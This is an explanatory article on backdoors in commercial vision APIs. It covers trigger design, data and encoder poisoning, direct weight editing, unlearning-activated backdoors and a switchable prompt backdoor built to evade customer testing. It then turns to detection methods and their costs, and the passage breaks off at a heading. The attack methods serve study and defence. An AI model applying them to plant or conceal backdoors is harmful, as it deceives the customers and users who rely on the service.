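# Backdoors in pay-per-query vision APIs, and why customers cannot easily audit them

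## How a vision API works and what a backdoor in it does

A vision API is a cloud service that takes an image, returns an answer about it, and charges a fee per query. The answer may be a label such as "dog", a set of scores, a caption or a list of numbers. Shops use these services to tag product photos, factories to spot faulty parts, and websites to block explicit pictures. The provider runs the model, and the customer pays for the queries and relies on the answers. Sometimes an intermediary (a reseller, gateway or marketplace) stands between the two.

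Customers normally have only black-box access to the model, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. The provider keeps white-box access, which covers the weights, code and internal activations. This matters because a model can contain a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other images, the model behaves normally. Nearly all the evidence about such attacks comes from models that researchers trained in a laboratory, so it shows what an attacker could do but very little about how often anyone has done it to a commercial service.

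### From upload to answer

A website for second-hand goods might send every photo its users post to a moderation service. Each request contains either the photo, encoded as text, or a web address from which the provider fetches it. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to Claude models, describes both methods and a third, which is to upload a file once and refer to it later by an identifier.

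The provider's software then usually changes the image before any model processes it. Anthropic shrinks a photo of 3840 × 2160 pixels to 2576 × 1449 for its newer models and to 1456 × 819 for the rest, then cuts the result into blocks of 28 × 28 pixels. OpenAI's *Images and vision* describes blocks of 32 × 32 pixels for many of its models, and a low-detail setting that gives the model a 512 × 512 version of the image. An attacker's trigger must survive these steps to work. A mark 40 pixels wide on the original photo is about 15 pixels wide once the photo is reduced to 1456 × 819, and about two pixels wide if a classifier shrinks the whole photo to 224 × 224.

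The model's encoder then turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings. The encoder usually belongs to a pre-trained model, one trained on a large general dataset before being adapted to particular tasks. Google Cloud's *Vision AI*, for example, states that the Cloud Vision API runs on Google's own pre-trained models. A much smaller set of task layers turns the embedding into scores for the classes the customer cares about. If e is the encoder and h the task layers, the whole model is f(x) = h(e(x)).

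*Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) describes a real content filter of this kind, made by FalconsAI. It uses a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The filter splits each 224 × 224 pixel input into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It outputs one probability for "normal" and one for "nsfw" (not safe for work), and the image gets the label with the higher probability.

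Providers differ in how much of the model's output they return to the customer. Suppose the filter computes 0.93 for "normal" and 0.07 for "nsfw". A service that returns scores sends both numbers, while a service that returns a hard label sends only the word "normal". A picture with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 gets the same hard label, so a customer who sees only the label cannot tell a clear case from a borderline one.

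### One shared model, many small add-ons

A provider can adapt a pre-trained model to a new task in several ways. Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights on images from the new task, which produces a separate copy of the model. Visual prompting leaves the weights frozen and uses labelled images to train a small set of extra inputs, called a prompt. The prompt can be a frame of pixels around every image or a handful of vectors that enter the transformer alongside the image patches. When a query arrives, the service adds the prompt, which the customer never sees, to the customer's image. A small task layer, or a table that maps the model's old classes to new ones, then produces the answer.

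Elsayed and colleagues showed that a fixed addition to the input can make a frozen model do a new task. They called this adversarial reprogramming. Cerreta and Costa recount that Elsayed's team learned a single perturbation that, added to every input, made a classifier for ordinary photographs recognise handwritten digits.

Prompts appeal to providers mainly because they take much less memory than fine-tuned copies of a model. A vision transformer of the size that FalconsAI uses has about 86 million weights, or 344 megabytes at four bytes each. A prompt made of fifty vectors of 768 numbers each has 38,400 numbers, or about 154 kilobytes. Fine-tuned copies for a thousand customers would take 344 gigabytes, and each copy has to stay in a processor's memory whenever its customer expects quick answers. A thousand prompts take 154 megabytes, plus the memory for one shared model.

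AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* shows the same economics from the customer's side, because Amazon's vision service sells both arrangements. A separate custom model costs $4 for every hour it runs, even if no images arrive. An adapter, a small add-on to the shared moderation model, can be trained on as few as 20 labelled images, and AWS bills its use per image. An adapter need not be a visual prompt, but the commercial logic is the same. In one of AWS's examples, a custom model processes 440,000 images in about 44 hours, at $0.40 per 1,000 images. With only 500 images an hour, the same model would cost $8 per 1,000. A separate model is therefore economical only for customers with heavy, steady traffic.

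A backdoor's reach also depends on how many customers share the component that contains it. A backdoor in the shared encoder can affect every customer whose add-on relies on that encoder, while one in a visual prompt affects only the customers whose images pass through that prompt.

### What customers get back in 2026, and at what price

Dedicated vision services mostly return labels, often with scores. For example, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* offers a confidence score with each label. Microsoft's *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools* offers tags, captions and embeddings. Embeddings give a customer a more direct view of the encoder than labels do. General models that accept images, such as Claude or GPT-6, return free text. A customer can ask for a one-word verdict or a confidence between 0 and 100, but the model generates that number as text, and it need not match any probability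 inside the model.

Dedicated services charge per image and per feature, so labels and face detection on the same photo count as two units. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* and Oracle's *AI Vision Pricing* both list prices this way. General models charge by the token, the unit in which they process both text and images. For Claude, each block of 28 × 28 pixels is one token, so an image of 1000 × 1000 pixels uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels makes 1,024 patches, which a multiplier of 1.2 raises to 1,229 tokens, priced at $4 per million. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's strongest public model at $8 per million tokens.

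| Service | Answer | List price per 1,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rekognition (AWS) | Labels or moderation labels | $1.00 for the first million a month, falling in steps to $0.25 beyond 35 million |
| Cloud Vision (Google Cloud, September 2025) | Labels | First 1,000 a month free, then $1.50; $1.00 beyond 5 million |
| Imagen (Google Cloud) | Embeddings; captions | $0.10; $1.50 |
| Azure Vision (Microsoft) | Embeddings | $0.10 |
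| OCI Vision (Oracle) | Image analysis | $0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | Text | $1.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Text | $5.18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Text | $10.37 |
| OpenAI's calculator example (OpenAI) | Text | $4.92 |

The figures for general models cover the image alone. The customer's written instructions and the model's reply cost extra. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Haiku 4.5's output at $5 per million tokens, so a 100-token reply adds $0.50 per 1,000 images. Anthropic halves all token prices on that list for customers who can wait for their answers. OpenAI and Google also sell cheaper models. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30. A customer testing a model for backdoors pays the same rates for every test image as for ordinary work.

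### The backdoor itself

Let f be the model, x an ordinary image and y its correct answer. Write T(x) for the same image with the trigger on it, and t for the target class, the answer that the attacker wants. A backdoored model then satisfies two conditions:

- f(x) = y on ordinary images
- f(T(x)) = t on images that carry the trigger

Neither always holds. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a review by Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), requires the first to hold only with very high probability, because even a sound model makes mistakes.

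In the example of the second-hand website, suppose the filter answers "allow" or "block". For an explicit photo, it correctly computes 0.97 for "block". A user then pastes a small chequered square into the lower right corner of the same photo and uploads it again. This time the filter computes 0.99 for "allow", and the photo goes online. A person would see at once that the photo is still explicit, but no one checks it because the site bought the filter to avoid manual review. The filter still blocks explicit photos from everyone who doesn't know about the square.

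To produce a backdoored model, an attacker usually stamps the trigger on some training images, changes their labels to the target class, and mixes them with normal training data. The model learns to classify normal images correctly and to assign images with the trigger to the target class. An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor because the test images do not carry the trigger.

Triggers differ in how they change the pixels. A patch trigger, such as the chequered square, overwrites a small region. BadNets, an early attack by Gu and colleagues, used a small square in the corner of handwritten digits and succeeded more than 99% of the time. A blended trigger faintly mixes a second picture p, which in one published example is a Hello Kitty drawing, into the whole image: T(x) = (1 − a)·x + a·p, where a is a small fraction such as 0.1. A near-invisible trigger adds a slight change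 d to the pixel values, T(x) = x + d, for instance by shifting each value two or three steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

Someone who uploads files controls every pixel, so they can use a very faint trigger if it survives the provider's resizing and compression. Gao and colleagues argue that a visible but unremarkable object works better for someone who walks past a camera, because changes in angle, distance and light would destroy an invisible pattern. Their example is a face recognition system that identifies anyone wearing black-framed glasses as an administrator.

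Backdoors also differ in which classes they connect. Most of the attacks studied send an image from any class to one target class. A class-specific backdoor works only on images from certain classes. In the content filter, the square might turn "block" into "allow" for pictures of weapons but not for explicit pictures, so a tester who tried the right square on an explicit picture would find nothing. A model can also have several triggers, each with its own target class. A backdoored traffic-sign reader could label a sign with a yellow sticker "speed limit 80" and one with a blue sticker "give way". Gao and colleagues found relatively few studies of these multi-trigger variants, so defences have had less testing against them.

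### Three measures

Benign accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that the model gets right. Say the website has 1,000 test photos, 500 that the filter should allow and 500 that it should block. A filter with no backdoor that gets 475 right in each group, or 950 in all, has a benign accuracy of 95%. A backdoored filter that gets 947 right scores 94.7%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

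Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's chosen answer. If the attacker stamps the square on the 500 photos that the filter should block and 490 of them come back as "allow", the rate is 98%. The rate depends heavily on which photos are stamped. The sound filter mistakenly allows 25 of those 500, so its rate is 5% even without a backdoor. If the attacker stamped all 1,000 photos, the sound filter's rate would be 50%, because the 475 harmless photos that it correctly allows would also count as successes. A fair measurement therefore excludes images that already belong to the target class.

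AUROC measures how well a detector separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of the suspect group gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen member of the clean group. Suppose a detector gives three triggered images the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean images 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The triggered image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. This example is input-level detection, which checks whether an image carries a trigger. Model-level detection checks whether a model contains a backdoor, and its AUROC is calculated the same way, with models in place of images.

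A detector with a high AUROC can still be tedious to use, because triggers are presumably rare. Suppose 100 of a million uploaded images carry a trigger, and the detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the clean images. It raises 10,089 alarms, of which 9,999 are false.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

People have known about adversarial examples for longer than backdoors. An adversarial example is an image with a tiny change that exploits an ordinary weakness to fool a vision model nobody has tampered with. The attacker uses the finished model's weights, or its answers to many queries, to work out which small change will make the model put that particular image in another class.

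To plant a backdoor, someone must interfere with the model or the service. The attacker can choose almost any trigger in advance, then use it on any image without any calculation at the moment of attack.

The distinction is less clear for a universal adversarial patch, a single pattern that fools a model without a backdoor on many images. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor because its effect is so similar. They note that the model's weaknesses determine what the patch looks like, whereas an attacker can freely choose a backdoor's trigger, and that a trigger usually succeeds much more often, especially when the attacker wants one specific answer. To a customer, both are differences of degree, so finding a small pattern that flips a filter's answers does not by itself prove that anyone planted it.

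In October 2026 Cerreta and Costa gave the name "Backdoor-as-a-Service" to a method that repurposes a classifier without modifying it. The method searches for image overlays that make the classifier's existing answers serve a second task. It made FalconsAI's filter sort faces as black or white with 73% to 86% accuracy. Despite its name, the attack exploits ordinary weaknesses, since nobody plants anything in the classifier.

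## Where a backdoor can enter the service

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the model's weights, its training data, the software around it, or the traffic between customer and provider. Several parties in the supply chain have access to at least one of these. They differ in what they could gain and how much evidence they would leave.

### Who could plant one

The provider has the most control. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first paper to describe the danger of letting someone else train a vision model. In its scenario, a user sends a trainer the design of a neural network and a set of training images, and gets the trained weights back. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so they accept the model only if it reaches a target accuracy on test images they kept aside, but a backdoored model can pass this check.

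They tried this on a system that finds American traffic signs in photos and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note that showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The three backdoored models had an average accuracy of 87.1% to 90.2% on ordinary photos, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor, and they classified 90% to 94% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The team also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

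The customer of a vision API is worse off than the user in that scenario, who chose the network's design and received the weights. Gu and colleagues point out that the simplest backdoor would be a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first one's answer. Their attacker can't add one because the user fixed the design, but an API provider can, and it can also switch the second network on only for some requests. The code, weights and training logs that would serve as evidence are all on the provider's machines. A provider might do this to sell a way past its filter, or because a government told it to, though it would risk losing its customers if anyone found out.

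An employee with access to the weights could plant a backdoor without the employer's knowledge. Training a backdoor into a model takes data and computing time, which both leave records, but Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker can edit the weights directly instead. The attacker first finds neurons that barely affect accuracy, by setting each neuron's output to zero and testing the model on about 100 images. The attacker then strengthens the connections into some of those neurons until they respond to the trigger and barely respond to ordinary images, and strengthens the connections from them to the score of the target class. In networks that scan an image with small pattern detectors, the attacker also replaces a few detectors with copies of the trigger's pattern. On four datasets, the edited models assigned images containing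 the trigger to the target class at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 3%.

The attacker in that work is an outside trainer, and the networks were small by today's standards. The method would also suit an insider, because it needs only a few images similar to the training data. It changes the weights file, so a provider that records a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) for each approved model would notice if its servers loaded a different file, unless the insider made the edit before approval. Hong and colleagues doubt that any scan can reliably find such edits, just as no scanner finds every piece of malicious code in a program. They suggest that outside trainers provide a cryptographic proof that they ran the training as agreed.

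An honest provider can also serve a backdoor without knowing it. Encoders are expensive to train, so many developers start from one that someone else published. A backdoor in a popular encoder reaches every service built on it, even though the publisher never sees the customers' images. A provider that trains its own encoder avoids this risk, but it still has to trust the sources of its training images.

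An intermediary can add a backdoor without access to the model. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the intermediary's server, so the intermediary can read the image, change it, send it to a different model or rewrite the answer. For example, its software could return "allow" whenever a photo has a chequered square in the corner. The customer would then be using a service with a backdoor, even though the provider's model is sound. A more ordinary motive for tampering is to charge for an expensive model, serve a cheap one and keep the difference. In either case, the same image may get a different answer when the customer sends it straight to the provider, and the provider's log of the request may differ from the customer's. Tests for swapped models try to find such differences from the answers alone.

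Some services retrain on images that users submit, which gives any account holder a little influence over the model. If an attacker only uploads triggered images with false labels, the provider may find the backdoor when checking the model before release. *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, USENIX Security 2024) describes a way to keep the backdoor dormant until the attacker wants it. The attacker uploads backdoor images together with camouflage images, which suppress the backdoor as long as the model has learned from both. Later the attacker asks the provider to delete the camouflage images, citing the right to be forgotten in European privacy law. When the provider removes their influence from the model, a process known as machine unlearning, the backdoor becomes active.

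In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, the attacker supplied 400 backdoor images and 200 camouflage images, roughly 1% of the 50,000 training images. After the deletion, the attack succeeded every time, and the model classified 93.26% of clean images correctly. The attacker also needed similar public images and a stand-in model, but not the provider's weights. The attack only works on a service that trains on user submissions and carries out deletion requests on the model itself. The account's uploads and requests leave a record, although the deletion may remove part of it.

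| Party | What it controls | What it could gain | Traces it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest provider | Weights, code, logs | Money or favour for letting chosen images through | Only in its own records |
| Insider | Weights or code, within their permissions | Bribes, sabotage, private use | Access logs; a changed checksum |
| Upstream supplier of a model | The encoder, before the provider adopts it | Reach into every service built on it | The weights, which the provider can inspect |
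| Intermediary | Images and answers in transit; choice of model | Resale margin; control over answers | Answers and logs that differ from the provider's |
| User who submits data | Some training images; deletion requests | A backdoor without access to the weights | Account history; the submitted images, unless deleted |

### How a poisoned encoder misleads an honest service

The inherited backdoor deserves the closest look because every party from the provider to the customer can be honest and still end up with it. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes how to build one. The attacker downloads a clean encoder, alters it and publishes the altered copy. The attacker doesn't know which images the provider will use to train its task layers and cannot interfere with that training.

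The attacker collects a reference image r from the target class, such as a photo of a truck found on the internet, and a pile of unlabelled images x. Let e be the clean encoder and g the altered copy. The attacker adjusts g until three things hold:

- g(T(x)) ≈ g(r), so any image with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as the truck.
- g(r) ≈ e(r), so the truck's own embedding stays where it was.
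- g(x) ≈ e(x), so ordinary images keep their embeddings and accuracy doesn't suffer.

Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The attacker adds the three average similarities, usually with equal weight, and trains g to maximize the total.

The provider then trains its task layers h on clean, correctly labelled images, including trucks, so h learns to output "truck" for embeddings in the region around g(r). When a user later submits an image of a ship with the trigger on it, the encoder maps it to that region and h outputs "truck". The task layers work correctly, but the encoder has given them the wrong embedding. Training does not correct this fault because no image in the provider's training data carries the trigger.

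In their first experiments, Jia and colleagues trained their own encoders on small photos and used a white square of 10 × 10 pixels in the corner of a 32 × 32 image as the trigger. On top of the encoders, they built classifiers for everyday objects, traffic signs and house numbers. With the backdoor, the classifiers gave the attacker's target answer for 95.0% to 99.7% of images with the square. With a clean encoder, they gave that answer for 2% to 12% of the same images in the object and traffic-sign tasks, and for up to 46% of the house numbers, because the target digit, one, was also the most common. The backdoor mostly changed accuracy on images without the square by less than one percentage point, except on house numbers, where accuracy rose.

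The researchers repeated the attack on two encoders released by Google and OpenAI. Google's was trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, and OpenAI's, called CLIP, was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. Success rates ranged from 98.9% to 100%. The backdoor also worked when CLIP was used for zero-shot classification, which requires no task training and compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a truck". The researchers poisoned their own copies of the encoders, and nothing suggests that the released versions contain a backdoor.

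All three conditions mattered. When the researchers dropped the second, success on the object task fell from 99.7% to 59.2%. When they dropped the third, success fell to 9.1%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76% to 50%.

The attacker's main difficulty is that somebody else trains the task layers. If those layers misclassify the reference image, the trigger leads to the wrong class. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with one truck photo, but only 11.6% and 0.2% of the time with two others, because the finished classifier didn't classify them as trucks. Using all three photos together raised the success rate to 99.2%, so an attacker can reduce this risk with little extra effort.

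The square is also easy to see. On Google's encoder, it measured 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, more than a fifth of the image's width.

### Poisoning the training data instead

An attacker who can't get a provider to adopt an altered encoder might still tamper with the training data of an honest one. CLIP-style training uses images and captions from the web, and nobody reviews them by hand. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested how many poisoned examples a backdoor requires. They placed a small chequered patch on various images and gave each one a caption that mentioned the target class, such as a sentence about basketball. The captions need to vary because, with a single caption, training could change how the model represents that sentence and leave the image encoder clean.

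Researchers added 300 image-caption pairs containing a trigger patch to a collection of three million (0.01%), and the patch then caused the intended misclassification about half the time in zero-shot classification. Two unrelated images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for images without it. Making the model misread one specific image without any trigger took far fewer examples. Three poisoned examples among three million gave a 40% chance of success.

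If the same share were enough for a training set of CLIP's size, the attacker would need to place 40,000 pairs on the web, which is a lot but far from impossible. The experiments used much smaller collections, so this figure is only a rough guide. The attacker also has less control than in BadEncoder. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor that worked in zero-shot classification could fail once someone trained a simple classifier on the same embeddings, and they could not explain why.

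### What survives adaptation

Many services train only a small task layer on top of a frozen encoder. Any backdoor in the encoder remains because training doesn't change the encoder's weights. A visual prompt also leaves those weights unchanged, but it alters the encoder's input, which could weaken a trigger.

Retraining more of the model weakens the backdoor but does not necessarily remove it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean photos of Swedish ones. The new model got 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs right, but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. A Swedish model built from an American one without the backdoor got 72.7% of ordinary signs and 70.2% of stickered signs right. The sticker still caused errors, but far fewer than in the original model, which had misread more than 98% of stickered signs. The attacker could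 strengthen the effect by finding the neurons that respond to the sticker and multiplying their input weights by 20 before publishing the model. Accuracy on stickered signs then fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%, and a careful buyer might notice that drop.

A backdoor is harder to carry over when the task changes from classification to object detection. A detector has to draw a box around each object, so it relies on different features from a classifier, which gives one label to the whole image. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why an ordinary trigger fails after this change. The detector may ignore the trigger pattern after fine-tuning, and the poisoned classifier may have linked the target class to the trigger together with its background, whereas the backdoor works in a detector only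 if the class is linked to the trigger alone.

Their attack gives the trigger the texture of the target class, because models for many tasks use texture. It also trains the model on the trigger with no photo behind it. They transferred the attack from classifiers trained on ImageNet to object detection and to segmentation, in which a model outlines objects pixel by pixel. After fine-tuning, the detector draws a box around the trigger and reports an object of the target class where there is none. They also tried the attack on a large vision transformer and on a system that locates objects in three dimensions for self-driving cars.

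General models that read images and reply in text can also be backdoored through their image encoder. Many of them combine a language model with a published encoder that stays frozen throughout training. LLaVA, a widely used open model, is built on CLIP in this way. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, a method that attacks only the encoder. The trigger makes the encoder represent any photo as a picture the attacker has chosen. The language model then describes that picture fluently and answers follow-up questions about it.

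This takes much finer control than fooling a classifier. A classifier may use 512 numbers per image, while these models can use more than 40,000, all of which have to resemble the target picture's. Data poisoning doesn't give an attacker that much control. When Liu and Zhang tried two poisoning attacks, including the one by Carlini and Terzis, the similarity to the target rose by only about 0.03.

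BadVision therefore works in two stages. It first leaves the clean encoder unchanged and searches for a faint change d to the pixels that already pulls many different images towards the target. It then retrains the encoder to complete the effect. This changes the weights less than training it to respond to an arbitrary white square would. The retraining also teaches the encoder to behave normally under any other faint disturbance. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time and caused a relative error of 77.6% in visual understanding across eight benchmarks. The trigger is too faint for a person to see, but it may not survive the resizing and compression of a commercial service.

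### Checking an encoder

Testing a finished classifier can miss a backdoor in its encoder. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) poisoned an encoder so that it represented images containing a trigger like images of the digit one. Two established scanners flagged a house-number classifier built on this encoder, but did not flag a traffic-sign classifier or an everyday-object classifier built on it, because neither of those classifiers had a class for the digit one.

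The detection method DECREE examines the encoder directly. A poisoned encoder gives every triggered image nearly the same embedding, which creates an unusually dense cluster. In one poisoned encoder, the average similarity between random images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE isn't given the trigger, so it searches for the smallest patch that gives all images similar embeddings. This patch is small for a poisoned encoder and large for a clean one, so DECREE uses its size to tell them apart.

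Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders and report consistently high detection accuracy, even with little or no access to the original training data. DECREE assumes a fixed trigger that works on images of every class. BadVision trains the encoder to ignore disturbances other than its trigger in order to defeat this kind of search, and Liu and Zhang report that it does. DECREE also needs the encoder's weights, because it improves a candidate trigger patch step by step by calculating how each change would affect the embeddings. A provider can therefore run it on a model before adopting it, but a customer without access to the weights can't.

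Two methods from 2026 need only embeddings, which some vision APIs sell. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests one image at a time. It divides the image into 256 squares and covers them one by one in random order, taking a new embedding each time. An ordinary photo's embedding changes gradually as more of the picture is covered. A triggered photo's embedding hardly changes at first, because the trigger dominates it, and then jumps once enough of the trigger is covered. The method groups the embeddings by distance and flags the image if they form more than one group.

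The detector caught between 83% and 97% of triggered images in five tests, including 97% for BadVision, where two older detectors caught 41% and 7%. However, it also flagged 17% to 28% of clean images. A website that receives a million clean photos would have to deal with at least 170,000 false alarms, which defeats the purpose of an automatic filter. Heavy compression also made detection fail on one version of CLIP when the JPEG quality setting fell below 40.

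The method is also expensive for a customer. It uses the first three quarters of the masking sequence, which requires about 192 embeddings per photo. At ten cents per 1,000 embeddings, the list price at both Google Cloud and Microsoft, this costs almost two cents per photo, or about $19,000 for a million photos. The method might suit a customer who wants to examine a few suspicious uploads, but it is unlikely to suit one who wants to check every upload.

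*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder with others. Large encoders from different developers tend to represent the same images as similar, even if their embeddings have different lengths and formats, but a trigger planted in one encoder should not affect the rest. The defender picks trusted reference encoders, such as Meta's DINOv2 and Google's SigLIP 2, and runs every image through all of them. The defender also trains a small network on clean images to distinguish matching sets of embeddings, which all come from the same photo, from mismatched sets, where the suspect encoder's embedding comes from a different photo. A triggered image produces a set that looks mismatched. A second version of the network repairs the suspect embedding by moving it towards what the reference embeddings imply.

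The defence cut the average success rate of seven attacks, including BadEncoder, on one encoder from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, compared with 77.5% on clean images. For two attacks on CLIP-style models, the success rate fell to zero.

The weak point is that the references must be trustworthy. Chen and colleagues tested a setup with four references and an attacker who could corrupt one or more of them. Corrupting one usually made little difference, but when it was SigLIP 2, the attack succeeded 26% of the time and accuracy on clean images dropped to 33%. With all four corrupted, the attack always succeeded. This is a concern if the references come from the same public hubs as the suspect encoder.

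This is the most practical of the three checks for a customer who can buy embeddings. It needs one paid embedding per photo, and the references can run on the customer's own computer. Training the small network also takes paid embeddings, but 100,000 of them cost only $10. But the customer would have to build their own classifier on the repaired embeddings. The provider's embedding product also may not use the same encoder as its moderation labels, in which case a clean result for one would be little evidence about the other. A customer who gets only labels can't use any of the three checks.

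### Known incidents

No commercial vision API is publicly known to have carried a backdoor. This is only limited reassurance, because a well-made backdoor would be invisible from outside and a provider that found one might not announce it. Still, the attacks described above have been shown only in the laboratory, and the related incidents on record are of other kinds.

In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. A common format for storing weights can also hold program instructions, which run when someone loads the file. Such code is ordinary malware that attacks the computer, and it doesn't make a model misread images. But providers download encoders from public hubs, and an attacker who took over a provider's server this way might be able to edit the weights there.

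Attackers have also compromised gateway software. In March 2026 they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to many AI providers. The code stole passwords and access keys. Nobody reported that it changed any answers, though malicious code in a gateway could do so.

The best evidence that some intermediaries change answers comes from services for language models. *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free services that forward requests, and caught nine of them inserting malicious code into the replies. Two services misbehaved only under certain conditions, which is close to how a backdoor works. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three resellers of well-known models, and nearly half of its identity tests failed. Both studies dealt with text, and the services were mostly cheap or unofficial, so their rates don't carry over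 to the large cloud companies. Still, apart from people who upload malware, dishonest intermediaries are the only attackers on the list that researchers have repeatedly caught.

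## Backdoors the provider can switch on and off

A provider that controls the whole service can switch a backdoor on and off. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) designed such an attack, called SWARM, in *Not All Prompts Are Secure*. The provider adds one extra vector to a customer's visual prompt to activate the backdoor, and removes it to restore normal behaviour. Without the vector, the model classifies images normally even when they carry the trigger, so a customer who tests the service at that time won't find the backdoor.

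Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, also studied an attack by a malicious cloud provider. Their backdoor is always active, so it has to survive every test the customer runs, but a provider that uses SWARM can turn the backdoor off before a test.

### How the switch works

In Yang and colleagues' scenario, customers give a cloud service some labelled images and perhaps a pre-trained model. The service trains a prompt for them and runs the adapted model behind an API. The provider controls the model and the prompt but not the images sent to the API, so somebody else has to add the trigger to them. On the second-hand website, this could be a seller who has paid the provider to let explicit photos through.

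SWARM trains a set of ordinary prompt vectors, or tokens, together with one additional switch token and a faint trigger pattern. Let f_off be the model with the ordinary tokens only, and f_on the same model with the switch token added. As before, x is an ordinary image, y its correct answer, T(x) the image with the trigger and t the target class. Training aims for three things:

- f_off(x) = y and f_off(T(x)) = y, so with the switch off the trigger has no effect.
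- f_on(x) = y and f_on(T(x)) = t, so with the switch on the trigger produces the attacker's answer and ordinary images still get correct ones.
- e_on(x) ≈ e_off(x), so an ordinary image gets nearly the same embedding in both modes.

Each line corresponds to one term in the error that training reduces. The same trigger must be harmless without the switch token and effective with it. This is possible because a transformer mixes information between all its tokens, so one extra token can change how the model processes a pattern in the image patches.

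The requirement about embeddings keeps the switch from damaging ordinary accuracy. When the researchers left it out, accuracy with the switch on fell from 76.4% to 69.8% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, which a customer who tracked accuracy might have noticed. When they left out the switch token and trained one prompt for both modes, accuracy fell to 36.6% and attack success to 66.4%, because the prompt was then trained to give two different answers for the same triggered image.

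One extra token takes very little memory, so a provider could easily store a separate one for each customer. Yang and colleagues treat the switch as a mode of the deployed model. But the model receives the prompt with each image, so a server could also add the token to a single request.

The provider could more simply build the backdoor into the surrounding software. SWARM's advantage is probably that the provider's own staff are less likely to spot it. A colleague can read a suspicious rule in the code, but a switch token is a row of numbers that looks much like the rest of the prompt. This would matter most to an insider who can edit stored prompts but not the code. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) concludes that prompts need their own security audits, even when the underlying model is frozen.

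### Results with the switch on and off

Yang and colleagues tested SWARM on 17 image-classification tasks from VTAB-1k, a benchmark that allows only 1,000 labelled images per task. The tasks range from recognising flowers to classifying satellite photos and medical images. The model was a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. These are the averages:

| Mode | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success rate |
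| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 61.48% | – | – |
| Switch off | 61.50% | 60.82% | – |
| Switch on | 59.95% | – | 97.90% |

The accuracies are low because some of the tasks are very hard. Without an attack, the model is 97% accurate on flowers but only 12% accurate on the hardest task. With the switch off, average accuracy is the same as without an attack. Turning the switch on lowers it by about 1.5 percentage points, but on a test of 1,000 images, chance alone often shifts the result by that much.

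The gaps on some tasks are larger than average. On SUN397, a collection of photos of places, accuracy was 47.8% without an attack and 43.5% with the switch on. On a task that uses street photos, the trigger lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 62.6% even with the switch off. A customer could discover that second gap only by testing with the trigger, which they don't have.

SWARM also did better than four older attacks, which had average success rates between 58.7% and 96.3% and lower accuracy on ordinary images. However, those attacks were designed for training a whole model, and the researchers let them change only the prompt. The comparison shows that SWARM suits prompts, but it is weak evidence of which attack is stronger in general.

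In *Exposing Functional Fusion*, another team (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared SWARM with other attacks and included three datasets that the original experiments had not covered. SWARM succeeded at least 97.6% of the time on all three. But accuracy on food photos was only 57.1%, while the other attacks kept it between 67.5% and 90%. A customer with a few hundred labelled photos would notice a model that bad, so SWARM is better hidden on some tasks than on others.

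### Why the detection tests found nothing

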